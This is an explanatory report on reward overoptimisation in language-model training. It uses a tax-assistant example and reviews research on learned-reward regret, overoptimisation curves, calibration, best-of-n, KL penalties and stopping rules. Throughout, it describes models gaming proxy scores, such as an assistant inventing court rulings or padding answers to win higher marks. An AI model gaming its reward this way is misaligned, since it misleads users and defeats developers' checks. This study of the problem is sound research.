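Extremal failure is hard to see in advance because the answers that cause it are rare in the audit. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, first released in 2024) states this problem precisely. It defines a policy's *regret* as the gap between its true outcome and the best possible one, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose a policy has high regret, and everything it does makes up less than a share ε of the audit distribution. Then some reward model ranks that policy as optimal even though the model's average error on the audit distribution is less than a share ε of the range of rewards.

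The proof constructs such a reward model by copying the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's actions, which it gives the maximum reward. The error on those actions is at most the full reward range, and they make up less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε.

An example calculated for this report shows the effect. For one common question, the tax assistant gives a poor answer half the time (mark 40, quality 40) and a good answer 49% of the time (mark 70, quality 80). The remaining 1% of the time, it cites an impressive but invented court ruling (mark 90, quality 10). The firm then trains the assistant with a KL penalty of weight β, and the table shows the optimal policy for each β.

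| β | Invented rulings | Average mark | Average quality | Correlation of mark and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 55 | 59 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4% | 66 | 70 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 13% | 71 | 70 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 80 | 43 | −0.99 |

The judge passes any ordinary static test, with a correlation of 0.89. The invented rulings add only 0.8 marks to its average error, and a random sample of 300 labelled answers would include about three of them. An isotonic map fitted before training would pool the marks of 70 and 90 and count both as about 79, because it can't give a higher mark a lower value. With no KL penalty, the assistant would invent a ruling every time, which is the worst of the three options and gives a regret of 1.

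Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret, as long as the audit distribution gives every option some probability. The less probable the rarest option is, the lower the error must be. In the example, a judge must overrate invented rulings by at least 70 marks relative to good answers before it prefers them, which adds at least 0.7 to its average error. A judge with a smaller average error therefore won't prefer them. But a real assistant can write an enormous number of different answers, most with a probability close to zero, so no judge is accurate enough for the guarantee to apply.

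The negative result shows that a reward model with low test error can still be disastrous, but not how often training produces such a model. Similar results hold for training with a KL penalty, so adding the penalty doesn't rule this out.

### Improvements have to match

In the table, the correlation changes along with the policy. For policies of this form, a short calculation shows how the correlation controls what happens to quality. Write the pressure as λ = 1/β, so that the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(λS). Differentiating the averages for one question gives

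dE[Y]/dλ = Cov(S, Y)

dE[S]/dλ = Var(S)

where the covariance and the variance are those among the *current* policy's answers. More pressure therefore always raises the average mark, as long as marks still vary. It raises quality only while marks and quality are positively correlated among the answers that the policy now writes. The correlation in the original audit determines only the first small step.

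*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that correlation is the wrong thing to check, because it doesn't show whether improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure increases. The talk compares optimisation to the Watt governor, a device that uses feedback to match a steam engine's supply of steam to demand. Optimising a surrogate likewise relies on feedback to make improvements in the surrogate match improvements in the target, and it stops being useful once they no longer match.

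The formula supports the argument, with one qualification. Correlation is still informative if someone measures it again on each new policy, within single questions.

Medical statisticians draw much the same distinction. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* examines how a surrogate can predict survival even when treatment-induced changes in it don't predict changes in survival. One reason is that a treatment can harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Improvements in the surrogate can still predict improvements in survival if the risk of lethal side effects is unrelated to the surrogate, but they may predict nothing if that risk grows in step with the benefit. Likewise, an assistant that is always slightly too brief is a smaller problem for the tax firm than one that invents more rulings the harder the firm trains it.

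Requiring the proxy and the true reward to improve together across all policies would be too strict. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, any non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. A firm can instead require the proxy and the true reward to improve together only across the policies its training passes through, and it can test this by labelling answers from before and after each training step.

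In the table, the step to β = 20 adds about 10 points to both the marks and the quality, while the step from 20 to 10 adds nearly 6 points to the marks and none to the quality, so the firm should stop at β = 20. But with 200 labels for each version and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the change in quality is about 4 points, so the test can't reliably detect a small decline.

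### Measured curves of overoptimisation

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced such curves over a wide range of pressure. Human ratings at every level would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the outcome. They called it the "gold" model. It labelled comparisons between answers, and on these labels the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d = √KL, the change in the gold score followed

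best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty. The gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score continues to rise.

In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The peaks were higher for larger proxy models. Both formulas are empirical fits with no derivation, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

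The curves show how a small model's scores diverge from those of a larger model of the same kind, so they may not carry over to human opinion. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, the gold score can keep rising after people start to find the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but found no clean rule for its effect. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues derived one. With M comparisons, their ceiling of σ√(2K) on the gain in true quality becomes

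σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is again the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which 2pM on average are relevant to the question. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the expected maximum of m normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log m).

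Under this bound, pressure beyond K ≈ log(pM) can't raise the ceiling, so a developer should increase the budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is 1%, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises the ceiling only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

The theory does not explain the downturn. The proof that a policy can get close to the ceiling uses as its proxy the expected quality of each answer given all the comparisons. This proxy is perfectly calibrated, meaning it is correct on average about whatever the policy picks. Extra optimisation pressure against it eventually stops helping but never does harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as errors in how reward models infer quality from their data.

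To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this score across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

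Very slow growth with data is therefore well supported, but the square root is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels contained noise (95.4% against 95.1%). The square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Because the researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The outcome was again a model's score.

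### A tutor trained on a teaching metric

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes an experiment from October 2026, which included human raters, on whether training a language model on a metric of good teaching makes it a better tutor. In the test, a tutor reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it makes five choices, such as how much support to give, each from four options. The metric scores each choice from −1 to +1 by comparing it with what theories of learning recommend for such a learner, then averages the 25 scores.

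They first had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview plan lessons for 2,000 invented learners, and the plans scored +0.29 on average. They picked the 30 lowest-scoring plans for correction and the 8 highest-scoring as controls. They couldn't retrain Gemini, so they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 cases whose target plans had the highest possible score.

Thirty-one trained educators, students in a graduate programme on AI and education, rated the plans from 1 to 5 in two rounds several weeks apart. In the second round, plans from the fine-tuned model replaced the 30 weak ones. The educators didn't know the metric or that some plans had changed.

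| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Expert rating, 30 corrected cases | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Expert rating, 8 unchanged cases | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The educators probably had not become stricter, because their ratings of the unchanged plans stayed steady. The switch from Gemini to Qwen could also have explained the result, so the researchers ran Qwen without fine-tuning on the same 30 cases. It scored +0.06 on the metric and varied its choices about as much as Gemini did. However, no educator rated these plans, so the only evidence that the two models were equally good to begin with comes from automatic measures.

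The fine-tuned plans gave the learner the same kind of activity five times in a row. This follows from the form of the metric. If a_t stands for the choices made for activity t, and c for the facts about the learner, the score is

S = (1/5) Σ g(a_t, c)

Each term depends on only one activity, and c is the same in every term, so the best choice for the first activity is also the best for the other four. Unless two options tie, only a plan that repeats that choice gets the top score. Suppose firm guidance scores 0.8 for a beginner and lighter coaching scores 0.3. A plan that moves from guidance to coaching after the third activity averages 0.6, while one that uses firm guidance for all five averages 0.8. A good teacher withdraws support because the learner has made progress, but the metric scores every activity as if the learner were still a beginner.

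Better scores for the individual choices would not remove this optimum. The researchers rescored the same outputs with the learner's stage and knowledge advancing during the plan. Repetition was then rarely optimal, and the fine-tuned plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the metric still did not match the educators' judgements.

The average score for how well the tutor adapts to learners also rose even though the tutor stopped adapting in one respect. The fine-tuned model gave all 200 new learners the same type of thinking task, iterative practice. Its score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four decisions raised the average from 0.30 to 0.42.

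### Does measurement validity imply optimisation validity?

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can describe existing behaviour accurately and still be harmful to optimise. This is logically correct, and the invented court rulings are an example. The correlation was 0.89 before training, and quality collapsed afterwards.

Their experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks from the headline figures, because they never established that the metric was valid. Before any fine-tuning, the metric had no detectable relation to the educators' ratings (ρ = −0.15, p = 0.39). The 30 lowest-scoring plans had an average rating of 4.46, and the 8 highest-scoring plans had an average of 4.39. The metric might have been invalid, or the ratings might have been too coarse to show its validity, since 90% of them were a 4 or a 5 and the educators did not agree on which plans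 were better. The researchers base their claim of validity on the metric's grounding in theory and on a standard checklist for benchmarks. The metric would have failed the tax firm's initial test, which compared the score with expert opinion, before anyone optimised it.

The fine-tuned plans also differed from the originals in more than their repetition. Each choice came with a short description, and the training targets took these descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases. The fine-tuned model copied the phrases almost word for word in 748 of 750 cases, so its descriptions no longer mentioned the learner. Educators may have rated the plans lower for that. They did notice the repetition. The two human coders found it mentioned in 19% to 25% of the comments on a corrected plan's weakest aspect, and in at most 3% of those on original plans. Plans whose raters complained of repetition averaged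 2.2, against 3.2 for the rest. But most comments didn't mention repetition, and even the plans without that complaint were rated more than a point below the originals.

The researchers worked out the highest-scoring plan for each learner and trained the model to imitate it, so the fact that every plan became repetitive mainly shows that the imitation succeeded, not that an optimiser discovered those plans. Their claim that the failure doesn't depend on the strength of the optimiser is true of which plan scores highest, but not of whether a tutor ends up producing it. The untuned Qwen model produced no fully repetitive plans on the training cases, so choosing the best of four of its drafts would have raised the score without causing the collapse. Four versions of the fine-tuning were more cautious, each correcting one type of decision and leaving the others varied. They achieved at most about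 a third of the gain in the metric, and no educator rated their plans.

These cautious versions matter in practice because a developer wants to know how far the score can rise before the teaching gets worse. To find out, the developer would need educators to rate plans from the untuned model and plans produced under several levels of optimisation pressure, with the model's own descriptions in place of the stock phrases.

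## Does calibrating a score change what an optimiser does with it?

Suppose the tax firm calibrates its judge and then uses the calibrated marks to select the assistant's answers or to train it. In some cases the assistant will give customers exactly the same answers as it would have with the raw marks. In others, calibration will stop quality from falling however hard the firm optimises. The result depends on whether calibration changes the order of the answers to a question, and on whether the optimiser uses only that order or also the gaps between marks.

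### Corrections that change nothing

Best-of-n picks the draft with the highest mark, so it uses only the order of the marks. A strictly increasing calibration map keeps that order, so the customer gets the same answer as before.

KL-penalised training also responds to the gaps between scores. At β = 0.1, the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.7 made the first answer about 7 times as common as the second. If calibration changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.75, the ratio drops to about 1.6 (√e). Calibrating with a straight line, a + bS, has the same effect as keeping S and dividing β by b. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, noise made up half of a mark's distance from the mean, on average, so calibration halves every gap and has the same effect on the trained assistant as doubling β.

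Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one question changes neither best-of-n nor the KL-penalised policy. Best-of-n compares only drafts for the same question, so their ranking stays the same. In the KL-penalised policy, adding c to every score multiplies every answer's weight by exp(c/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A firm that adjusts its scores for question difficulty can therefore make its monthly report much more accurate without changing any answers.

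Landesberg tested calibration with five judges on about 500 Arena prompts, each with four candidate answers. Isotonic regression raised the correlation between scores and reference labels by 23% on average. The share of the possible gain that best-of-4 selection achieved fell by only 0.3 percentage points. That change can come only from ties, because isotonic regression can give different scores the same value but never reverses their order.

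A correction that uses other features, such as length, can change the ranking of the answers. When Landesberg included length, the correlation rose by 38% and the share of the possible gain rose by 2.6 points. But among pairs with no tie in either the judge's scores or the labels, the two agreed 3.7 points less often, probably because length now decided many pairs that used to tie and was right only slightly more often than chance. Because such a correction changes which answers win, it is shaping as well as calibration. Training on it may also lead the assistant to exploit a different bias, a problem Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

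### Why a perfectly calibrated reward cannot be overoptimised

Best-of-n and the optimal KL-penalised policy have something in common. Each multiplies an answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor w that depends only on the question and the score:

π′(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · w(x, S(x, y))

For the KL-penalised policy, w is proportional to exp(S/β). For best-of-n, w depends on how the score ranks among the scores of the possible answers, provided the firm breaks ties between drafts at random.

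Consider all the possible answers to one question that the judge marks 80. Optimisation may make this group more or less common, but it multiplies the probability of every answer in the group by the same factor. The mix within the group therefore stays the same, and so does its average quality:

E_π′[Y | x, S = s] = E_ref[Y | x, S = s]

If a calibration map is correct for each question under the reference policy, it stays correct under the optimised policy, however strong the optimisation pressure.

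Now suppose the firm optimises a reward R that is itself perfectly calibrated. Among the reference policy's answers to any question, those with a reward of r have an average quality of r. This remains true after optimisation, so average quality always equals average reward, and any increase in one is an equal increase in the other. For KL-penalised training with pressure λ = 1/β,

dE[Y]/dλ = Cov(R, Y) = Var(R)

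which is never negative. Overoptimisation would require R to rise while Y falls, so it is impossible here.

Perfect calibration is more than the firm needs to prevent a decline. It is enough that, among the reference answers to a question, a higher mark never means lower average quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at rank u, where ranks run from 0 to 1 as in the derivation of the KL formula. With the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ from that derivation, the average quality of the selected answer is

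V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

If Q never falls, V never falls as n grows. V also never has more turning points than Q.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler pattern, in which quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the pressure increases. This is correct if Q changes direction at most once, but if Q changes direction twice, V can too. With Q(u) = u − ½u³⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, V rises to 0.79 at n = 10, falls to 0.64 at n = 160 and rises again to 0.96 at n = 10,000. So a firm that sees quality start to fall can't be sure it has passed the best n.

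Calibration therefore prevents overoptimisation only if it changes how the optimiser treats scores in the range where Q falls. A strictly increasing map keeps those scores in the same order, so best-of-n results decline exactly as before. Isotonic regression maps all the scores in that range to the same value, and a map that is allowed to decrease reverses their order.

### An example with three answers

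*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a question. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature.

| Answer | Probability | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward's correlation with quality is about 0.88, because the model almost always gives answer A or B and the reward ranks those two correctly. But C, the worst answer, has the highest reward.

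The next table shows the average quality of the optimal KL-penalised policy for three versions of the reward. Gans gives the starting value of 0.743 and the limit of 0.4 for the raw reward, and the other figures are calculated from his numbers.

| β | Raw reward | Isotonic calibration | Exact calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.865 | 0.886 |
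| 0.035 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.400 | 0.880 | 0.900 |

With the raw reward, quality peaks at about 0.862 near β = 0.035 and then collapses as β falls further. At β = 0.005, the model gives answer C 69% of the time, and the average reward is still rising.

Exact calibration replaces each reward with the true average quality at that reward, so C drops from first place to last. Isotonic calibration can't reverse the order, so it merges A and C and gives both their average quality, (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4)/0.51, or 0.88. Because their rewards are now equal, the policy keeps A and C in their original ratio of 49 to 2 however small β becomes, and quality approaches 0.88 as β shrinks. The isotonic reward is wrong for A and C individually but right on average for the two together, which is all the preservation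 result requires.

The result depends on how the optimiser breaks ties. If best-of-n picks at random among tied drafts, its quality also approaches 0.88. If it breaks ties by the raw reward, it chooses C again, and quality approaches 0.4 as n grows. A program that returns the first highest-reward answer it finds could also return C.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

The preservation result assumes that the map is correct for each question, even at rare high scores, and that the optimiser changes the probabilities of answers based only on their scores.

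Firms usually fit one map using answers to many questions, because few customers ask exactly the same thing. Even if that map is right on average at every mark, it can be wrong for the answers to every single question. Suppose half of the tax firm's questions are hard and half are easy, and the assistant pads half of its answers to each kind with irrelevant detail that impresses the judge.

| | Mark | Quality |
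|---|---|---|
| Hard question, plain answer | 50 | 40 |
| Hard question, padded answer | 60 | 30 |
| Easy question, plain answer | 60 | 90 |
| Easy question, padded answer | 70 | 80 |

Across all questions, answers that score 50 have a quality of 40, those that score 60 have an average quality of 60, and those that score 70 have a quality of 80. This mapping from score to quality is perfectly calibrated for the pooled answers and rises steadily. But within each question, the worse answer gets the higher score, so an assistant that maximises the calibrated score pads every answer. The firm expects average quality to rise from 60 to 70, but it falls to 55.

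Real judges are probably not this bad. In Landesberg's main test, scores and labels were still positively correlated within a prompt, so a pooled map would be more likely to exaggerate the gains than to reverse them. The risk is still substantial, because most of the variation in that test was between prompts. To estimate how scores relate to labels within a question, the firm needs the adviser to mark several answers to the same question.

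Rare high scores cause a different problem, because an optimiser selects for answers that are scarce among the labels. In best-of-64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% by score. Gui and colleagues show that if two Q curves differ only in the top share δ of ranks, their average qualities differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of quality. A defect in the top 2% can therefore lower average quality by at most 8% of the range at n = 4, but by up to 64% at n = 50. In Gans's example, best-of-n with the raw reward reaches its highest quality, 0.84, at n = 4 and falls to 0.58 at n = 50.

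Fifty randomly chosen labels would miss answer C 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The result then depends on how the firm estimates C's value. Isotonic regression stays flat above the highest labelled reward, so it gives C the same value as A, 0.9. The firm then expects a quality of 0.9 and gets 0.88. A straight line through A and B would give C a value of 0.94, and strong optimisation would lower quality to 0.4.

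Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends largely on how often the judge makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that are true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme scores come mostly from excellent answers, and best-of-n keeps improving. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, because bad answers are as likely as good ones to receive a huge error. The quality of the chosen answer then returns to that of a random draft. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random if they are largest for bad answers.

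In practice, Gui and colleagues found few such failures. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, the few failures at the top of the score range were all in code generation. In a test with 256 answers to each maths problem, no reward model showed a clear decline when given both question and answer. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, the share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64 and had dropped by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout but hid the text of the question, so the unusual format may have caused it. These tasks have answers that a program can check, and a test with 32 answers can't show what would happen with 1,000.

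Training can also favour some answers over others with the same score. The formula exp(S/β) describes the best possible policy, not the policies that training produces on the way there. Even in a simple model in which every answer has its own adjustable parameter, a step of *policy gradient*, the usual training method, changes that parameter in proportion to the answer's current probability. If two answers have the same above-average score, the step therefore raises the probability of the more common one by a larger factor. Suppose some of the assistant's answers marked 90 cite real rulings and others cite invented ones. If the invented ones are more common, training will at first make answers marked 90 worse on average than they were in the audit.

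Neural networks complicate this further because their answers share parameters. Rewarding one answer that contains a confident citation can make confident citations more likely in other answers, including ones the old assistant almost never wrote. Adding a length penalty also breaks the condition, because the factor w then depends on length, but including length in the calibration map restores the guarantee. The firm can't make a similar correction for changes it doesn't know about, and it can detect those only by labelling the new assistant's answers.

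### Calibration cannot supply missing information

A perfectly calibrated reward may be safe to optimise but not worth optimising. If a judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, calibration gives them all the same value, so selecting by score doesn't improve the answers.

How much selection achieves depends on ρ, the correlation between scores and labels within a prompt. If scores and labels are normally distributed and never tie, best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain for any n, because an answer whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected label ρ·s standard deviations above average. In Landesberg's main best-of-4 test, ρ was 0.27, so the expected share was 27%. The judge achieved 21%, and ties probably explain much of the shortfall.

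These figures measure agreement with the study's reference labels, which are scores between 0 and 1 stored with each answer by an earlier evaluation pipeline. Landesberg takes these scores as given, calls them proxies for true quality, and doesn't say who or what assigned them. They may come from a language model, since Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark has the same mix of policies and used GPT-5 as its oracle. But the judge in this test was GPT-5, so if GPT-5 also assigned the scores, the overall correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low.

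If much of the problem is ties, asking the judge which of two answers is better should help more than calibration. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain that was captured rose from 21% to 61%. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which makes both methods look better than they are. The evidence is more convincing for the 3,662 pairs that had tied when each answer was scored separately, although the labels favoured one. The judge almost always chose between them, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

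Comparing pairs lost its advantage in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% of the possible gain by comparing pairs and 26% by marking answers separately. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 69% and 80% respectively. Comparing pairs also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% with separate marks is hard to reconcile with the 21% in the main test. A firm would have to test both methods on its own answers.

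It should also test them on several drafts from one assistant, because the main study compared answers from different policies. In a pilot with four drafts from the same model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so this result is a reason for caution more than a reliable estimate.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

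Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring draft immediately, but training improves the policy in small steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be very slow even when the reward ranks every answer correctly. The speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are among the answers the policy is likely to write. If these scores are nearly equal, a small change in the policy barely changes the average reward, so the gradient is small.

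They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward or the average outcome by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(R)^(−1/3), where Var(R) is the variance of the starting policy's rewards, averaged over prompts. This lower limit is weak, since cutting the variance to an eighth only doubles the limit. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

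In their main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, for six passes through the training prompts. They used scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, as the true outcome. They made one reward by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and trained five ordinary reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. On a common scale, the compressed reward had a variance of 0.11 and ranked every pair correctly. The five ordinary models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly.

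The compressed reward raised the true outcome more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM. That advantage was temporary, since the gains from ordinary models level off sooner with longer training and may reverse. In best-of-n, the compressed reward would do as well as ArmoRM because both rank responses in the same order.

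Calibration often compresses scores too. The variance of E[Y | S] is never larger than that of Y, and it is small when the judge's scores predict Y poorly. If calibration shrinks all gaps by the same factor, the firm can compensate with a lower β and larger training steps. It can't compensate where isotonic regression has merged two marks, because both then get the same reward.

A large variance doesn't guarantee good results either. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. One had the largest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true outcome to rise as much. The best reward model differed between language models. A firm therefore can't choose a reward model by accuracy alone. It also has to check how the reward model scores answers from the assistant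 it wants to train.

### Predicting first and applying preferences afterwards

Gans's three-answer example is part of a wider argument that developers should usually train a model to predict outcomes accurately, and apply their preferences only when they use the predictions.

Suppose the tax firm wants the adviser to check risky answers before they reach customers, and an undetected error costs nine times as much as an unnecessary check. The firm can train a model to estimate the probability that an answer contains an error, and send the adviser every answer for which it is at least 10%, which is 1/(1 + 9). Or it can build the nine-to-one ratio into the training objective, so that the model learns directly which answers to flag. If learning required no resources, both methods would lead to the same decisions.

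In practice, limited data and model size make fine distinctions hard to learn, and Gans argues that building preferences into a model can reduce the benefit of learning these distinctions. Suppose half of the answers have a 2% chance of an error and half have a 14% chance. A model trained for accurate probabilities separates the two groups, and the firm checks the second. A model with built-in preferences might learn the distinction less well and sort the answers into two mixed groups, with error rates of 7% and 9%. Neither reaches the 10% threshold for checking, so the firm checks nothing. Changing the threshold afterwards can't separate the risky answers from the safe ones.

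Gans proves that separating prediction from preferences is at least as good for every decision that depends on such a yes-or-no outcome. The proof assumes that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable to the training process. That assumption can fail for ordinary weighted objectives, depending on how the developer scales the weights. The proof also assumes that one of the two resulting predictors is clearly more informative than the other. Separation also has the practical advantage of avoiding retraining when costs change. If an undetected error becomes nineteen times as costly as a check, the firm only has to lower the threshold to 5%.

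The main exception is when people can't make good use of probabilities. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode well-calibrated predictions with their own less accurate judgement. A cruder model with built-in preferences is better when the effort it saves users is worth more than the information it loses. The developer may not have to choose, because an accurate predictor can also be used to produce a simple recommendation to check or not.

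Gans applies similar reasoning to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model on a reward model learned from people's preferences, usually with a KL penalty. If the reward equals true quality and the developer's goals never change, this training can only help. But if the goals may change, for example from brevity to caution, a model trained hard for one goal rarely produces the best answers for the other. A developer who keeps the original model and selects among its drafts can adapt to the new goal by changing the selection rule.

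The theorem behind this comparison strongly favours selection because it assumes a selector that knows the current goal, scores every possible answer correctly and always finds the best one. A real selector has a limited number of drafts and an imperfect score. Separation makes it easier to change the goal but doesn't correct the score. In the three-answer example, a developer who leaves the model untouched and selects drafts by the raw reward still ends up with answer C as n grows.

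## How can the optimisation pressure itself be changed?

A developer who can't correct a misleading score, like the raw reward in Gans's example, can still change how the optimiser uses it. The tax firm can train less, penalise some changes to the assistant more than others, flatten the top of the reward scale, combine several judges, or remove some of the assistant's options. Each method requires some knowledge of where the score is wrong, and removing one error from a score can push the assistant towards another.

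### Training less

In KL-penalised training, increasing the penalty weight β reduces the optimisation pressure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested the penalty on a language model, with a large reward model as the outcome and a smaller one as the proxy. Training without a penalty lowered the average outcome from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. But they chose the best β by looking at the outcome, which the proxy was supposed to replace.

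Stopping early raises the same problem of knowing when to stop. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that uses a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the outcome, so it doesn't require measuring the outcome itself.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" treats a policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The average reward is a linear function of position, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until some action's probability reaches zero. At that point it has hit a face and has to move along it. If the direction that raises the proxy fastest is less than 90° from the direction that raises the outcome fastest, the outcome always rises until training reaches the first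 face, but it may fall after that.

An example calculated for this report shows both stages. The tax assistant starts by giving three kinds of answer equally often: poor (mark 40, quality 20), concise (mark 70, quality 80) and padded (mark 80, quality 60).

| | Poor | Concise | Padded | Average mark | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 63 | 53 |
| First face | 0% | 43% | 57% | 76 | 69 |
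| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80 | 60 |

The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in average proxy score) / (distance moved) < G · sin θ

where G is the value of this ratio in the proxy's steepest direction and θ is the largest angle the firm considers possible. In the example, G is 29.4 and the true angle is 33°, so the threshold is 16.0. Between the first face and the end the ratio is only 7.1, so the firm stops at a quality of 69 instead of going on to 60.

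The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any outcome within the angle θ could fall. If padded answers were really worth 80 and concise ones 60, the true angle would be only 5°, and stopping at the first face would give a quality of 71 instead of 80. The firm could safely continue past that face only if it knew the angle was below 14°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids, where they generated both rewards. Without the rule, the outcome rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the outcome can fall as far as it would without the rule.

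The angle is hard to estimate for a language model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements, but the angle gives equal weight to every possible answer, however rare. In Gans's example, the reward's correlation with quality is 0.88 on the answers the model usually gives, yet the angle calculated from his numbers is exactly 90°, at which the rule does not guarantee any improvement.

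### Scores with extreme errors

A KL penalty works by penalising changes that make a rare answer common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection fails when the errors in a score are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

The proof constructs a policy that gives outputs with scores above t a total share of c/t and otherwise leaves the reference policy as it was. This raises the average score by at least about c. If p is the reference policy's probability of a score above t, the KL cost is roughly

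(c/t) · log(c/(t·p))

With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases. The table, calculated for this report, compares a heavy tail (p = 1/t³) with an exponential tail (p = e⁻ᵗ), using c = 10.

| t | Share of outputs above t | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
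| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by 10 to 15 points in every row. Under the heavy tail, a policy can achieve this rise while hardly changing its answers, so their average quality stays about the same. The closed-form optimum from KL-penalised training doesn't exist for a heavy-tailed score, because the average of exp(S/β) is infinite for every β.

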